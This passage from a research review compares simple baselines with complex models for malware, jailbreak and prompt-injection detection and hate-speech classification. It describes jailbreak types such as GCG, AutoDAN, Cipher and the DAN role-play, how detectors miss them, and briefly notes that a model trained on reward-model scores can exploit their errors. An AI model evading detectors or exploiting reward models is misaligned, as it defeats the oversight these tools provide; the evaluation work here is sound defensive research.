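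| Boxplot rule | Intrusions | 0.998 | 99.6% | 0.1% |

The SVM missed 3.7% of the flaws, while VulDeePecker, a neural network with 18 times as many parameters, missed 18.2%. Their AUROCs were similar, so that metric alone would not have shown the difference.

Arp and colleagues traced VulDeePecker's predictions back to the tokens that contributed most. These included brackets and commas, which appear throughout both safe and unsafe code, and placeholders that often stood for buffer sizes. Some buffer sizes occurred almost entirely in one class. Of 116 buffers with a size of 32, 115 were in snippets without a flaw. Arp and colleagues concluded that the network was relying on combinations of such accidental patterns. The network could have used the order of tokens across the whole snippet, but a model that sees only three tokens at a time did better, so the network probably gained little from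 this ability. VulDeePecker's data preparation also cuts every snippet to 50 tokens and replaces the numbers, which sometimes makes it impossible to tell whether the data will fit in the buffer.

The SVM trained on the same snippets as the network and may well have used the same accidental patterns. Its higher score is a good reason to doubt that the network learned anything deep about code, but it does not show that the SVM would find flaws in real software.

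The intrusion data had a more obvious problem. They came from a two-hour recording of a small network of PCs and smart devices, in which a simulated infection with the Mirai malware began after 74 minutes. The number of packets then changed so sharply that counting them was enough to detect the attack. All the harmless traffic also seemed to stop then, which suggests somebody may have merged separate recordings. Arp and colleagues did not trace Kitsune's decisions as they had VulDeePecker's, so it is less clear what Kitsune relied on. They also say that the boxplot rule might miss Mirai in real traffic and that Kitsune might detect other attacks. They argued that this test gave no reason to prefer Kitsune, the more complicated system, which was designed for devices with little computing power.

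Simple models learn shortcuts too. In another experiment, Arp and colleagues trained a linear SVM on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores. It caught 96.4% of the malware, but 84.6% when the malicious apps also came from Google Play. One of its five strongest signs that an app was harmless was the address of the Google Play website, so it had partly learned to tell the stores apart.

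### Drebin and the Android re-runs

The features for that SVM came from Drebin, an Android malware detector that Daniel Arp and other researchers published in 2014. Drebin lists what an app contains, including the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. Each possible item is a feature, set to 1 if the app has it and 0 if not, and a linear SVM learns a weight for each feature. This is close to a word-count classifier, with permissions and function calls in place of words.

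In *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors*, Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2022) set out to compare Drebin with nine other detectors from 2014 to 2019. Only two of the ten had public code, so they rebuilt most of them from the papers. They dropped MultimodalDL because its paper left out necessary details, and another detector because their version performed far worse than the published one. They chose the settings of the remaining eight by cross-validation on the training data, so Drebin and the other seven had about the same chance to perform well.

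The first test used the favourable conditions common in the literature, with equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps, all from the same years. Drebin ranked first, catching 95.3% of the malware with a false-alarm rate of 4.3%. Its kappa, which measures agreement with the labels beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.91. DroidDet and MaMaDroid ranked next, both with a kappa of about 0.85.

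Molina-Coronado and colleagues then made the conditions more realistic, one at a time. Each cell gives the detection rate and then the false-alarm rate:

| Condition | Drebin | DroidDet | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 95.3% / 4.3% | 93.6% / 8.8% | 93.0% / 8.5% |
| One malicious app to ten harmless ones | 74.0% / 1.7% | 68.6% / 1.3% | 51.3% / 0.8% |
| Disguised apps | 79.6% / 13.6% | 58.6% / 2.9% | 53.3% / 4.8% |
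| Newer apps (2016 to 2019) | 78.7% / 17.1% | 75.2% / 10.8% | 72.1% / 8.6% |

Drebin, DroidDet and MaMaDroid all got much worse, but Drebin still did best when malicious apps were fewer and when they were disguised. On newer apps, Drebin caught the most malware but also raised the most false alarms. Its kappa there was 0.616, slightly below DroidDet's 0.643 and MaMaDroid's 0.635. The detectors were not set to a common false-alarm rate, so their detection rates are only roughly comparable.

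The disguised apps had renamed parts, rearranged code and encrypted contents. The results for them may be too good, because Molina-Coronado and colleagues drew the apps from the whole 2012 to 2015 collection, most of which they had used for training. That could explain why Drebin's false-alarm rate was lower on apps with only renamed parts (1.2%) than on untouched test apps.

Drebin's lead also depended on how repeated apps were handled and how malware was labeled. Nearly half the malware apps were repeats, with exactly the same system-call counts as another app. Removing repeats from both the training and test data lowered Drebin's kappa to 0.868 and raised DroidDet's slightly to 0.853, cutting the gap from about 0.06 to 0.015. The labels mattered even more. The main tests counted an app as malware if at least seven antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and left out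 apps with one to six flags. When a single flag was enough to count as malware, Drebin caught only 73.1% of malware with a 22.7% false alarm rate, and three other detectors balanced detection and false alarms better.

An early linear method was very hard to beat, but the comparison barely tested deep learning because only one of the eight detectors was a deep network. The rebuilt version of that network caught 47.2% of the malware, compared with 98.1% in the original paper. That paper did not explain how some of the features were chosen, so the rebuilt version may understate the original's performance.

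### Where deep models win

*Benchmarking Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Caragea and colleagues, 2025) re-examined DetectBERT, a deep model that feeds an app's code through a language model similar to BERT. DetectBERT's developers had reported an F1 score of 0.97, compared with 0.96 for both Drebin and an image-based neural network. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, so a detector needs both to be high to score well. The 2025 paper added five standard models on the same data, using features like Drebin's. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.98. A random forest and a nearest-neighbour method each scored 0.97, an SVM 0.96 and naive Bayes 0.86. All five needed much less computing than DetectBERT.

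The lead is small, at one point after rounding, and the set-up may have slightly helped the standard models. Liu, Caragea and colleagues ranked the features by how informative they were in the dataset, tried lists of several lengths and kept the one that worked best. If test apps influenced that choice, this was data snooping. They also could not repeat DetectBERT's test on apps newer than its training data, because the published files did not include that split. They describe their results across all the deep models as mixed.

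Some wins for traditional models are weak evidence. *Detection of Malicious Android Applications* (Rathore, Sahay and colleagues, 2021) found that a random forest beat deep networks with an AUROC of 0.994. But the malware came from the old Drebin collection and the harmless apps were from 2018, so a model could have scored well by telling old apps from new ones.

Deep learning's best result comes from the largest comparison, which a separate group ran. In *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 detectors, six of which use deep learning, and tested them on samples from a collection of 221,310 apps. One was MultimodalDL, the detector that Molina-Coronado and colleagues had been unable to rebuild. It uses most of the same information as Drebin but has a separate neural network for each kind of feature and another to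 combine their outputs.

| Detector | Type | F1 with 10% malware | F1 with 50% malware | F1 on apps from 2021 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Traditional | 0.722 | 0.791 | 0.857 |
| HinDroid | Traditional | 0.731 | 0.819 | 0.900 |
| HomDroid | Traditional | 0.734 | 0.816 | 0.888 |
| RAMDA | Deep | 0.636 | 0.841 | 0.723 |
| MultimodalDL | Deep | 0.782 | 0.907 | 0.879 |

The first two columns show scores for detectors trained on the same data, in which 10% of the apps were malicious, and differ only in the test set. The last column shows scores for the same detectors retrained and tested on a smaller, newer collection.

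With 10% malware, which is roughly the real proportion, MultimodalDL had the highest score of the 12 detectors. In a test set of 200 malicious and 1,800 harmless apps, it caught 172 of the malicious ones and Drebin caught 135, but it also raised about 68 false alarms to Drebin's 39. Its lead may not be secure, because in another experiment in the same study the full version of MultimodalDL scored only 0.726, about the same as Drebin, and improved to 0.776 when one group of features was left out. On the newer apps, HinDroid and HomDroid both beat it.

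The deep models had little advantage when 10% of the test set was malware, with an average F1 of 0.689 compared with 0.676 for the traditional models. At 50% malware, the averages were 0.83 and 0.76. RAMDA catches more malware than Drebin but raises many more false alarms, so it scores higher than Drebin when half the apps are malicious and lower when a tenth are. Many papers test on equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, which would put RAMDA ahead even though Drebin would do better in a real app store.

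The deep models also lost effectiveness more slowly. After two years, most kept around 60% of their original effectiveness, while many traditional models dropped to about 50%. The two exceptions among the deep models read raw code rather than selected features. This is the clearest general advantage for deep learning in the comparison, and an ordinary test on apps from the same period as the training data would not reveal it.

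Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that data preparation could matter as much as the choice of model. In a small test with 4,000 apps, a random forest had an F1 of 0.929 with features from one reverse-engineering tool and 0.865 with features from another. A neural network scored 0.916 with features from the first tool. As with the different versions of BM25, a baseline can look weak because of a tool that a paper barely mentions.

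### What security adds, and how much carries over

Search researchers could mostly test a new method against a well-tuned old one on the same documents. In security, the result of that comparison can change after publication because attackers respond. Liu, Zeng and colleagues attacked ten of the detectors with a method that uses a substitute model to find the most influential features, then changes them until the detector gives the wrong answer. The attack succeeded 98.8% of the time on average, and every time against both Drebin and MultimodalDL. So MultimodalDL, the more complex model, was no safer than Drebin against a deliberate attack. It did better against random changes to an app's features, which never fooled it but fooled Drebin in 23.7% of cases.

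This applies directly to prompt-attack detectors, whose opponents can rewrite a jailbreak as often as they like. It may be a bigger problem for them than for malware detectors. An app that steals text messages has to ask Android for permission to read them, and Drebin can count that request. A jailbreak does not need any particular word, so a word-count classifier has fewer reliable features to use, and Drebin's good results on disguised apps may not carry over. Attackers matter less for harmful-content classifiers when users are not hiding anything. Reward models have no outside attacker in the usual sense, although a model trained on their scores can learn to exploit their mistakes.

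Changes over time affect all three families, since new jailbreaks appear, users ask about new topics, and reward models score answers from models that keep improving. The Android results are a reason to test on data from after the training period before deciding that a simple baseline is good enough, because two methods that tie on current data can get worse at different rates. Rare attacks are a problem for any classifier that screens live traffic, but they matter less for reward models, which choose between responses rather than search for a rare bad one.

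Arp and colleagues point out that an unnecessarily complex model is more likely to overfit, takes more time and money to run, and gives attackers more ways to attack it. On apps from 2020, Drebin trained in 23 seconds, MultimodalDL in about two and a half hours, and the slowest deep model in almost 18 hours. But one traditional detector took more than 14 hours, and once trained, MultimodalDL checked apps slightly faster than Drebin did. Much of the time and money spent on a guard model goes to running it, because a large language model has to read every prompt. A guard model may also be vulnerable to the same kinds of manipulation as the model it protects.

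These drawbacks do not always justify choosing the simplest method. Arp and colleagues also note that attackers may find it easier to evade a model that depends on only a few features. A short keyword list has this weakness.

### No comparable survey of safety classifiers

Nobody appears to have surveyed the baselines in safety-classifier papers as Arp and colleagues did for security or Yang and colleagues did for search. The closest is the 2025 survey of jailbreak defences by Wang and colleagues. It sorts the defences by how they work and compares their protection, effect on ordinary use and efficiency, but it does not count how many of the original papers included a simple baseline or assess how well they tuned it. The audit by Abbasi and colleagues covered a different pitfall, the share of attacks in test sets.

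A survey of every paper on prompt-attack detectors from a few conferences would be fairly easy to do. Reviewers could record whether each paper tested a keyword filter or a TF-IDF classifier, whether that baseline had the same training data as the new method, and how many settings the researchers tried for each of the two. Until someone does this, the evidence on safety classifiers consists of individual comparisons and re-runs. Researchers may be more likely to re-run results that already look doubtful, so published re-runs may overstate how common the problem is.

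## Prompt-attack detectors against word-count classifiers trained on the same data

A word-count classifier is most informative as a baseline when it is trained and tested on the same prompts as the new detector. Several teams have run such comparisons on prompt-attack detectors since 2025. Word-count classifiers performed nearly as well as linear probes but usually worse than language models fine-tuned for the task. However, most of the tests used new prompts from the same sources as the training data, where shortcuts work well.

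### Probes and naive Bayes on the same prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025; not the Wang and colleagues who surveyed jailbreak defences) compared linear probes with naive Bayes. They trained the probes on activations at the last token of each prompt, using seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each experiment, they combined one of seven sets of malicious prompts with one of four sets of harmless prompts and held back 20% of the prompts for testing. Many of the malicious prompts are plain harmful requests without a jailbreak.

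The probes got more than 98% of the test prompts right in every combination. Naive Bayes, using single words and pairs of words, got between 84% and 100% right, and more than 95% in most combinations. Wang and colleagues tried phrases of one, two and three words and ignored any that occurred in only one prompt, but they report no other tuning. More tuning might have narrowed the gap.

The small test sets make these scores less precise than they look. The study used at most 500 prompts from each dataset, so a test set had at most 200, and the difference between 98% and 95% was six prompts or fewer. Accuracy also depends on the mix of prompts. The malicious set MaliciousInstruct has 100 prompts. If it is combined with 500 harmless prompts, a classifier that labels everything harmless is 83% accurate, so naive Bayes may have missed many attacks where it scored lowest.

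### The fall on new datasets

Wang and colleagues next trained probes on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, plus one malicious set, and tested them on three datasets the probes had not seen. Dolly contains only harmless prompts, so its errors are all false alarms. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only malicious prompts, so accuracy on them is the same as the detection rate. Five of the fourteen results show the range:

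| Chat model | Malicious training set | Accuracy on familiar data | False alarms on Dolly | Detection on HarmBench | Detection on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 15.4% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma-3-4b | ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8% | 9.4% | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Gemma-3-27b | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
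| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

Larger models did no better than small ones. The Gemma-3-27b probe flagged a tenth of Dolly's harmless prompts and none of HarmBench's malicious ones. One possible reason is that Alpaca consists largely of commands and ForbiddenQuestions of questions. A probe trained on the two could do very well by classifying questions as malicious, but it would then miss HarmBench's requests, which are mostly commands.

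A low detection rate at a single threshold can mean that a probe ranks attacks badly, or only that its threshold is too high. The first row of the table is consistent with any AUROC from about 0.25 (far worse than chance) to about 0.89. The AUROC would be about 0.89 if the missed attacks all scored just below the threshold, as nearly all the suffix attacks did when Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK. Publishing the AUROC would have shown how well the probe ranks attacks. Either way, a company that kept the original threshold would miss most of them.

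Wang and colleagues did not run naive Bayes on the new datasets. Its performance might have dropped more or less than the probes' did, so these results cannot show whether using activations is worth the extra computation on unfamiliar prompts.

### Harmless prompts with malicious phrasing

To find out what the probes relied on, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the malicious prompts while keeping the grammar, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The cleaned prompts are harmless, so a good detector should not flag them. A Gemma-3-4b probe trained on Alpaca and AdvBench was 99.0% accurate on the original test data but 24.4% accurate on the cleaned prompts, flagging about 76% of them. Across three chat models, two harmless training sets and four malicious ones, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the cleaned prompts.

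GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned AdvBench prompts without changing their harmless meaning. False alarms fell from 76% to 17% for Gemma-3-4b, from 79% to 4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 74% to 0.2% for Qwen2.5-14B. The original phrasing must therefore have caused most of the false alarms.

This is good evidence that the probes had learned a shortcut, but the fault may lie in the training data, which contained no harmless prompts phrased like AdvBench's. More varied harmless examples might have trained the probes to ignore the phrasing. The cleaning also produced some odd text, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", because Wang and colleagues asked for substitutes that resembled the original words. Wang and colleagues also did not test reworded malicious prompts. If the probes classify anything in GPT-4o's style as harmless, they would misclassify those too.

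The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Wang and colleagues attribute these false positives to the alarming words, but phrasing could also explain some of them, because many malicious prompts are phrased as similar questions. Testing similar questions without the alarming words would separate the two causes.

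Wang and colleagues asked three of the chat models whether prompts were safe, and the models were between 96.5% and 100% accurate on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. Asking the model needs no training data, and on HarmBench it worked far better than a probe trained on other datasets. However, it requires an extra query for every prompt.

### What a tie can mean

Wang and colleagues reason that if naive Bayes does about as well as a probe, the probe may also be relying on surface patterns. Similar performance alone is weak evidence of that, because it has three possible explanations.

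Both methods may have learned the same shortcut, in which case both should fail when it is missing or appears in harmless text. The probes did fail on the cleaned prompts, but nobody ran naive Bayes on them. If naive Bayes instead relied mainly on words such as "bomb", it would have let the cleaned prompts through and beaten the probes on that test.

The test may also be too easy to separate the methods. When one method scores 99% and the other 97%, even a much better detector could barely score higher. Probes on the first layer, where a model has barely begun to combine the words of a prompt, still classified 94% to 98% of familiar data correctly, which suggests that the test was easy. Fixing this would take harder prompts rather than a better baseline.

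Or the task may be easy. If most real attackers paste well-known jailbreaks from websites, certain words identify attacks, and a company would be right to use a word-count classifier. That classifier could stop working once attackers learned which words to avoid. Testing for this requires prompts collected after the training data, as in the Android malware studies.

The evidence suggests that the probes rely on a shortcut and that the test is easy. There is much less evidence about naive Bayes, and no good reason yet to think it could replace a probe.

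### Word counts against BERT

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) compared TF-IDF with BERT on 1,483 jailbreak prompts and 13,735 ordinary ones, all shared online by users. They added copies of prompts altered by translating them into Spanish and back and swapping in synonyms. They then trained and tested each classifier on 30 random splits of the data.

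They use BERT in two ways. In some rows of their results, BERT stays fixed and only supplies features to another classifier. In the last row, they fine-tuned all of BERT to detect jailbreaks.

| Text features | Classifier | AUROC | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Logistic regression | 0.954 | 15.1% |
| TF-IDF | Extra Trees | 0.986 | 4.2% |
| TF-IDF | LightGBM | 0.987 | 6.6% |
| Fixed BERT | Logistic regression | 0.912 | 18.9% |
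| Fixed BERT | LightGBM | 0.906 | 21.5% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | BERT | 0.997 | 1.7% |

Extra Trees and LightGBM both combine many decision trees. With either of them, TF-IDF clearly beat fixed BERT features and clearly lost to fine-tuned BERT. Hawkins and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates, but their accuracy figures imply about 3% for TF-IDF with Extra Trees and 1.6% for fine-tuned BERT, so BERT did better on both kinds of error. (One row of their results, for a recurrent network, must contain a mistake, since it lists 93.3% of jailbreaks as caught and 12.0% as missed.)

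TF-IDF with logistic regression missed about nine times as many jailbreaks as fine-tuned BERT, and TF-IDF with Extra Trees missed about two and a half times as many. Many papers use only logistic regression as a baseline, which here would have made BERT's gain look much larger.

Random splits may also have helped BERT. Hawkins and colleagues do not say whether they kept altered copies of the same prompt together when they split the data. If some copies were in the training set and others in the test set, a large model could score well partly by recognising near-copies of prompts it had memorised. TF-IDF could benefit too, though synonyms and translation change the words it counts.

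The most common keywords in the jailbreaks help explain why word counts did so well. They include "OpenAI", "ethical", "guidelines", "jailbreak" and "DAN", the name of a well-known role-play jailbreak. People who write jailbreaks often mention the rules they want the model to break. Hawkins and colleagues found that "OpenAI" was more typical of jailbreaks than of ordinary prompts.

The study also tested whether fine-tuned BERT could catch new kinds of jailbreak. Each test removed one of five types from the training data, such as prompts that invoke a special administrator mode, and measured detection on that type. Detection ranged from 92% for ethical appeals to 100% for two of the types. The study ran this test only on BERT, so it cannot show whether BERT's lead over TF-IDF grows or shrinks on new types.

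The test was also easier than it sounds. Three of the five types belong to the same broader group, so closely related types stayed in the training data. Another classifier, which was a little over 80% accurate, assigned most of the type labels, so the training data probably also included some prompts of the supposedly new type.

### Perplexity filters and keyword lists

Many detection papers use a perplexity filter as their simple baseline. It needs no training on attacks, but its results depend heavily on how researchers set it up.

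*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proposed a detector called FJD. It adds a sentence such as "You are a good Assistant" to the prompt, measures how confident the model is about the first token of its reply, and treats low confidence as a sign of a jailbreak. One of the attacks tested in the paper, Cipher, gives the model instructions and worked examples in a code. On Cipher prompts, FJD's AUROC was between 0.822 and 0.991, depending on the chat model, while a perplexity filter's was between 0.007 and 0.027.

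An AUROC that close to zero means the filter separated the two classes almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. The filter treated only high perplexity as suspicious, and cipher prompts had lower perplexity than ordinary prompts because they follow a fixed format. Reversing the filter's scores would give an AUROC between 0.973 and 0.993, better than FJD on five of the six chat models. Chen and colleagues noticed the low perplexity, and in an appendix on handwritten attacks they describe the filter as "essentially performing reverse detection".

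The researchers could have chosen the filter's direction on validation data, or flagged both unusually high and unusually low perplexity from the start. Reversing the filter after seeing the test results would be unfair. They did use training data to choose among about 200 values for FJD's temperature, a setting that spreads out the model's confidence scores. A two-sided filter would still have been a narrow defence, because it would mostly detect Cipher's template. On one group of handwritten jailbreaks, the filter's AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.53, so reversing it would gain almost nothing.

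A perplexity filter's threshold matters as much as its direction. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench prompt. With Llama 2, the filter caught 98.6% of attacks by GCG, a method that adds a string of gibberish to a harmful request, and none by AutoDAN, which writes fluent text. The survey of jailbreak defences by Wang and colleagues applied the same rule to prompts from JailbreakBench. That filter caught 38% of GCG attacks on Llama 3 and none of the attacks of eight other kinds. The attacks targeted different models, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. But under this rule the threshold depends on a single prompt, so one request with unusually high perplexity can raise it and let more attacks through.

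Candogan and colleagues proposed a detector, SPD, that caught 99.75% of the GCG attacks and all of the AutoDAN attacks on Llama 2. SPD is a support vector machine that uses the probabilities of the first few tokens of the model's reply, and they trained it on 100 examples of each attack. None of the four other detectors in their main comparison was trained on attacks. AutoDAN typically modifies one handwritten jailbreak, so its prompts probably share many words. A TF-IDF classifier trained on the same 200 attacks might therefore have caught most of the AutoDAN prompts.

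On another chat model, Vicuna, SPD caught 94% of attacks overall and the perplexity filter caught about 43%. But SPD also flagged about 12% of harmless prompts, compared with less than 3% for the filter. The detection rates are not directly comparable because the detectors had different false-alarm rates.

These papers rarely compare trained detectors with keyword lists or regular expressions, which match patterns of characters. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes several such filters, including one that an earlier paper used as a baseline against jailbreaks, but it did not test a pattern filter for prompts. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Candogan and colleagues compared their detectors with one. When the papers do use keyword lists, it is usually to check whether a model has refused, by looking for phrases such as "I cannot". They therefore provide almost no evidence on how a well-maintained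 list of jailbreak phrases would compare with a trained detector.

### Same-data comparisons from 2026

*MIPIAD* (2026) compares classifiers based on TF-IDF, a weighted word count, with a neural detector on English and Bengali prompt injections hidden in text that a model reads. The TF-IDF classifiers had F1 scores of 0.73 with logistic regression and 0.77 with a support vector machine, while the neural detector had 0.89. Combining the neural detector with TF-IDF raised the score to 0.92, so the word counts contained some information that the neural detector had missed.

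The TF-IDF baseline in that study used strings of one to three characters, too short to contain most words. Longer strings might have narrowed the gap. *MIPIAD* suggests that TF-IDF did as well as it did because the attacks came from synthetic templates with recognisable wording. If so, it could do worse on attacks that people wrote.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also found that fine-tuned transformers, the family of neural networks that includes BERT, did best on new prompts from familiar sources. But TF-IDF had the best overall score on one of the unfamiliar test sets, which included harmless prompts chosen to resemble injections.

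*PIDS-Bench* used common default settings for TF-IDF and two fine-tuned transformers. It reports that these settings were not tuned extensively, so more tuning of both types of model could change the ranking.

Another comparison keeps the text encoder the same and simplifies the classifier that uses its output. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, fine-tuned an encoder so that harmful prompts were close together and far from harmless ones. Their detector, JDPI, groups each class into clusters and labels a new prompt according to the nearest cluster centre. The baseline was a logistic regression on the output of the same encoder.

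The logistic regression was more accurate than JDPI on all three benchmarks in the main comparison, by 0.3 points on two and 1.8 on the third. Adding detailed cluster features to the regression raised its AUROC by at most 0.0016, so nearly all of the performance came from the fine-tuned encoder. JDPI's main practical advantage is that it needed 66% to 75% fewer labelled examples. The study did not include a word-count classifier, so its results cannot show how much the encoder added over word counts.

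### When only one side trained on the benchmark's data

Comparisons can also unfairly favor simple classifiers. Researchers often train a small model on part of a benchmark, then test it on the rest against a guard model as its developer released it. The small model has learned the benchmark's phrasing, mix of topics and definition of an attack, while the guard model may have learned none of these.

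Qiu and Li made this comparison alongside the fairer one, which makes it possible to see what the training was worth. They tested Llama Guard 3-8B, a later version of Llama Guard, without further training:

| Benchmark | Llama Guard 3-8B AUROC | Logistic regression AUROC | JDPI AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 0.678 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.728 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| BeaverTailsQA | 0.704 | 0.894 | 0.877 |

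On WildGuardMix, JDPI beat Llama Guard by 0.308 and the logistic regression beat Llama Guard by 0.309, so JDPI's clusters explain none of the gap. Qiu and Li state that only their method had adapted to each dataset. A company with thousands of labelled examples from its own service can still expect training on them to help a lot, but the result does little to help a company without such examples choose a detector.

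*The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) reports a similar win for a method close to a word count. Corll trained a linear support vector machine on short strings of characters from 5,000 carefully selected public prompts and tested it on 524 others. Its F1 score was 0.921, compared with 0.591 for Prompt Guard 2, a released detector from Meta with 22 million parameters. It took less than a millisecond per prompt, while Prompt Guard 2 typically took 49 milliseconds.

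The published percentages imply that the test had 248 attacks and 276 harmless prompts. The support vector machine caught 238 attacks and raised 31 false alarms, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 110 and raised 14. Their precision was almost the same, at 88% and 89%, but the support vector machine had about twice the false-alarm rate, so part of the gap in attacks caught may come from Prompt Guard 2's stricter threshold. Corll concludes that careful selection of data can matter more than the size of the model. That may well be true, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of the data, because the detectors also differed in size and threshold. Fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 on the same 5,000 prompts as the support vector machine would test the claim directly.

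Changing only the threshold can produce a gap nearly half as large. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) combined three small neural networks into one detector. Raising the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 increased its F1 score from 0.77 to 0.92 on a test of 50 prompts. A released detector left at its default threshold could therefore lose a comparison by 15 points for this reason alone.

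A benchmark may also test a released detector on a task it wasn't built for. Neves and colleagues found that the prompt-injection detector protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score on their 50 prompts and zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. They attribute this to memorised public attacks. But the harmful half of those 200 prompts are plain harmful requests that contain no injection, so a detector meant only for injections should not flag them. GuardNet had an F1 score of 0.714 on the same prompts, compared with 0.667 for flagging all 200.

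## Harmful-content classifiers against keyword filters and linear text models

Word counts should detect harmful content more easily than jailbreaks, because hate speech often contains a slur and a request for a bomb recipe usually mentions explosives, while a jailbreak can use almost any words. Hate speech detectors also have the longest record of re-tests, because researchers were building them well before chatbots needed guard models.

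### Character counts against early neural networks

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt several published hate-speech detectors in *All You Need is "Love"* and trained four of them on each of four datasets. Two used character n-grams (strings of up to five characters), one with logistic regression and the other with a small neural network. The other two, CNN+GRU and LSTM, were larger neural networks that read the words in order. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and ordinary text.

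| Dataset | Logistic regression | Small neural network | CNN+GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in Wikipedia comments | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Hate speech among offensive tweets | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Racist or sexist tweets | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Tweets against refugees and Muslims | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that the choice of model matters less than the data and how people label it. The results on three of the four datasets fit this conclusion, with logistic regression tied for first or one point behind. It was seven points behind on the dataset where most of the harmless tweets were offensive, perhaps because swear words do little to separate harmful tweets from harmless ones there.

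The two approaches also made different mistakes. In *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (2017), a logistic regression on character n-grams recognised "femanazis", a misspelled insult that a neural network missed. The network caught a comment saying that black people love being victims, although no single word in it is hateful.

### Copied tweets and two prolific authors

Two other papers had reported much higher scores on the racist and sexist tweets, which Waseem and Hovy collected. Badjatiya and colleagues reported an F1 of 93% in 2017, and Agrawal and Awekar reported 94% in 2018. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, reran both systems with the original code, got almost the same scores, and found a mistake in each.

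Badjatiya and colleagues built their word features from all the labelled tweets, including the test tweets. When Arango and colleagues built them from only the training tweets, macro F1 fell from 93.1% to 73.1%.

Agrawal and Awekar made three copies of every hateful tweet before splitting the data. If 15% of the data is held out, the chance that both other copies of a held-out tweet are also held out is about 2% (0.15 × 0.15), so nearly every hateful test tweet had an identical copy in the training data. (The 38% figure in Arango and colleagues is the share of all hateful tweets with copies on both sides of the split.) Copying hateful tweets only in the training data, after the split, cut macro F1 from 94.5% to 79.6%.

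Arango and colleagues did not run a word-count baseline. The corrected scores are for three classes (racist, sexist and neither), so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.82 that logistic regression scored on two classes. But after the correction, there is no good evidence that the neural networks did better.

Two users had also written 65% of the dataset's hateful tweets, and Arango and colleagues calculate that a rule that only recognised those two users would have an F1 of 87%. When they kept each author's tweets entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, the two systems caught only 15.4% and 3.5% of hateful tweets. Part of that fall may have occurred because one user wrote 96% of the racist tweets, so the training data contained little racism by anyone else. A word-count classifier could have learned the two users' favourite words just as easily, so this flaw probably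 inflated its scores too.

Arango and colleagues then limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from another dataset. With no user in both the training and test data, macro F1 recovered to 78.4% and 75.8% for the two systems. These scores may also be too high, because only hateful tweets were added, and a classifier could score better by telling the two datasets apart. On a third dataset, F1 for the hateful class rose from about 21% to 53% for one system and from 22% to 62% for the other. Flagging every tweet in that dataset as hateful would have given an F1 of 59%.

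### Where the comparison stands now

*Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi, 2025) compared 38 models, including TF-IDF classifiers and fine-tuned versions of BERT. Its main dataset pools 48,049 posts from three sources. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and detection rates.

| Classifier | F1 | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
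|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 92.6% | 7.6% | 10.0% |
| TF-IDF with CatBoost | 89.6% | 15.2% | 6.3% |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 89.0% | 14.4% | 9.1% |
| Best neural network without pretraining on whole sentences | 88.6% | 13.4% | 12.0% |
| TF-IDF with naive Bayes | 85.3% | 12.5% | 24.3% |

RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, came first by less than a tenth of a point. BERT beat logistic regression by only 3.6 F1 points, but it missed about half as many hateful posts at a similar false-alarm rate. Logistic regression still beat the best of the older neural networks. As in search, large-scale pretraining gave neural networks a clear lead over a good word-count method.

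The pooled data make all these scores hard to interpret. In one source, 83% of posts were hateful, compared with 32% and 26% in the other two. A rule that flagged every post from the first source and no others, regardless of what the posts said, would have an F1 of 78.5%. About 69% of the "hateful" posts came from a category that the original annotators had labelled offensive but not hate speech, which probably favours models based on word counts. The pool also includes the Waseem and Hovy tweets.

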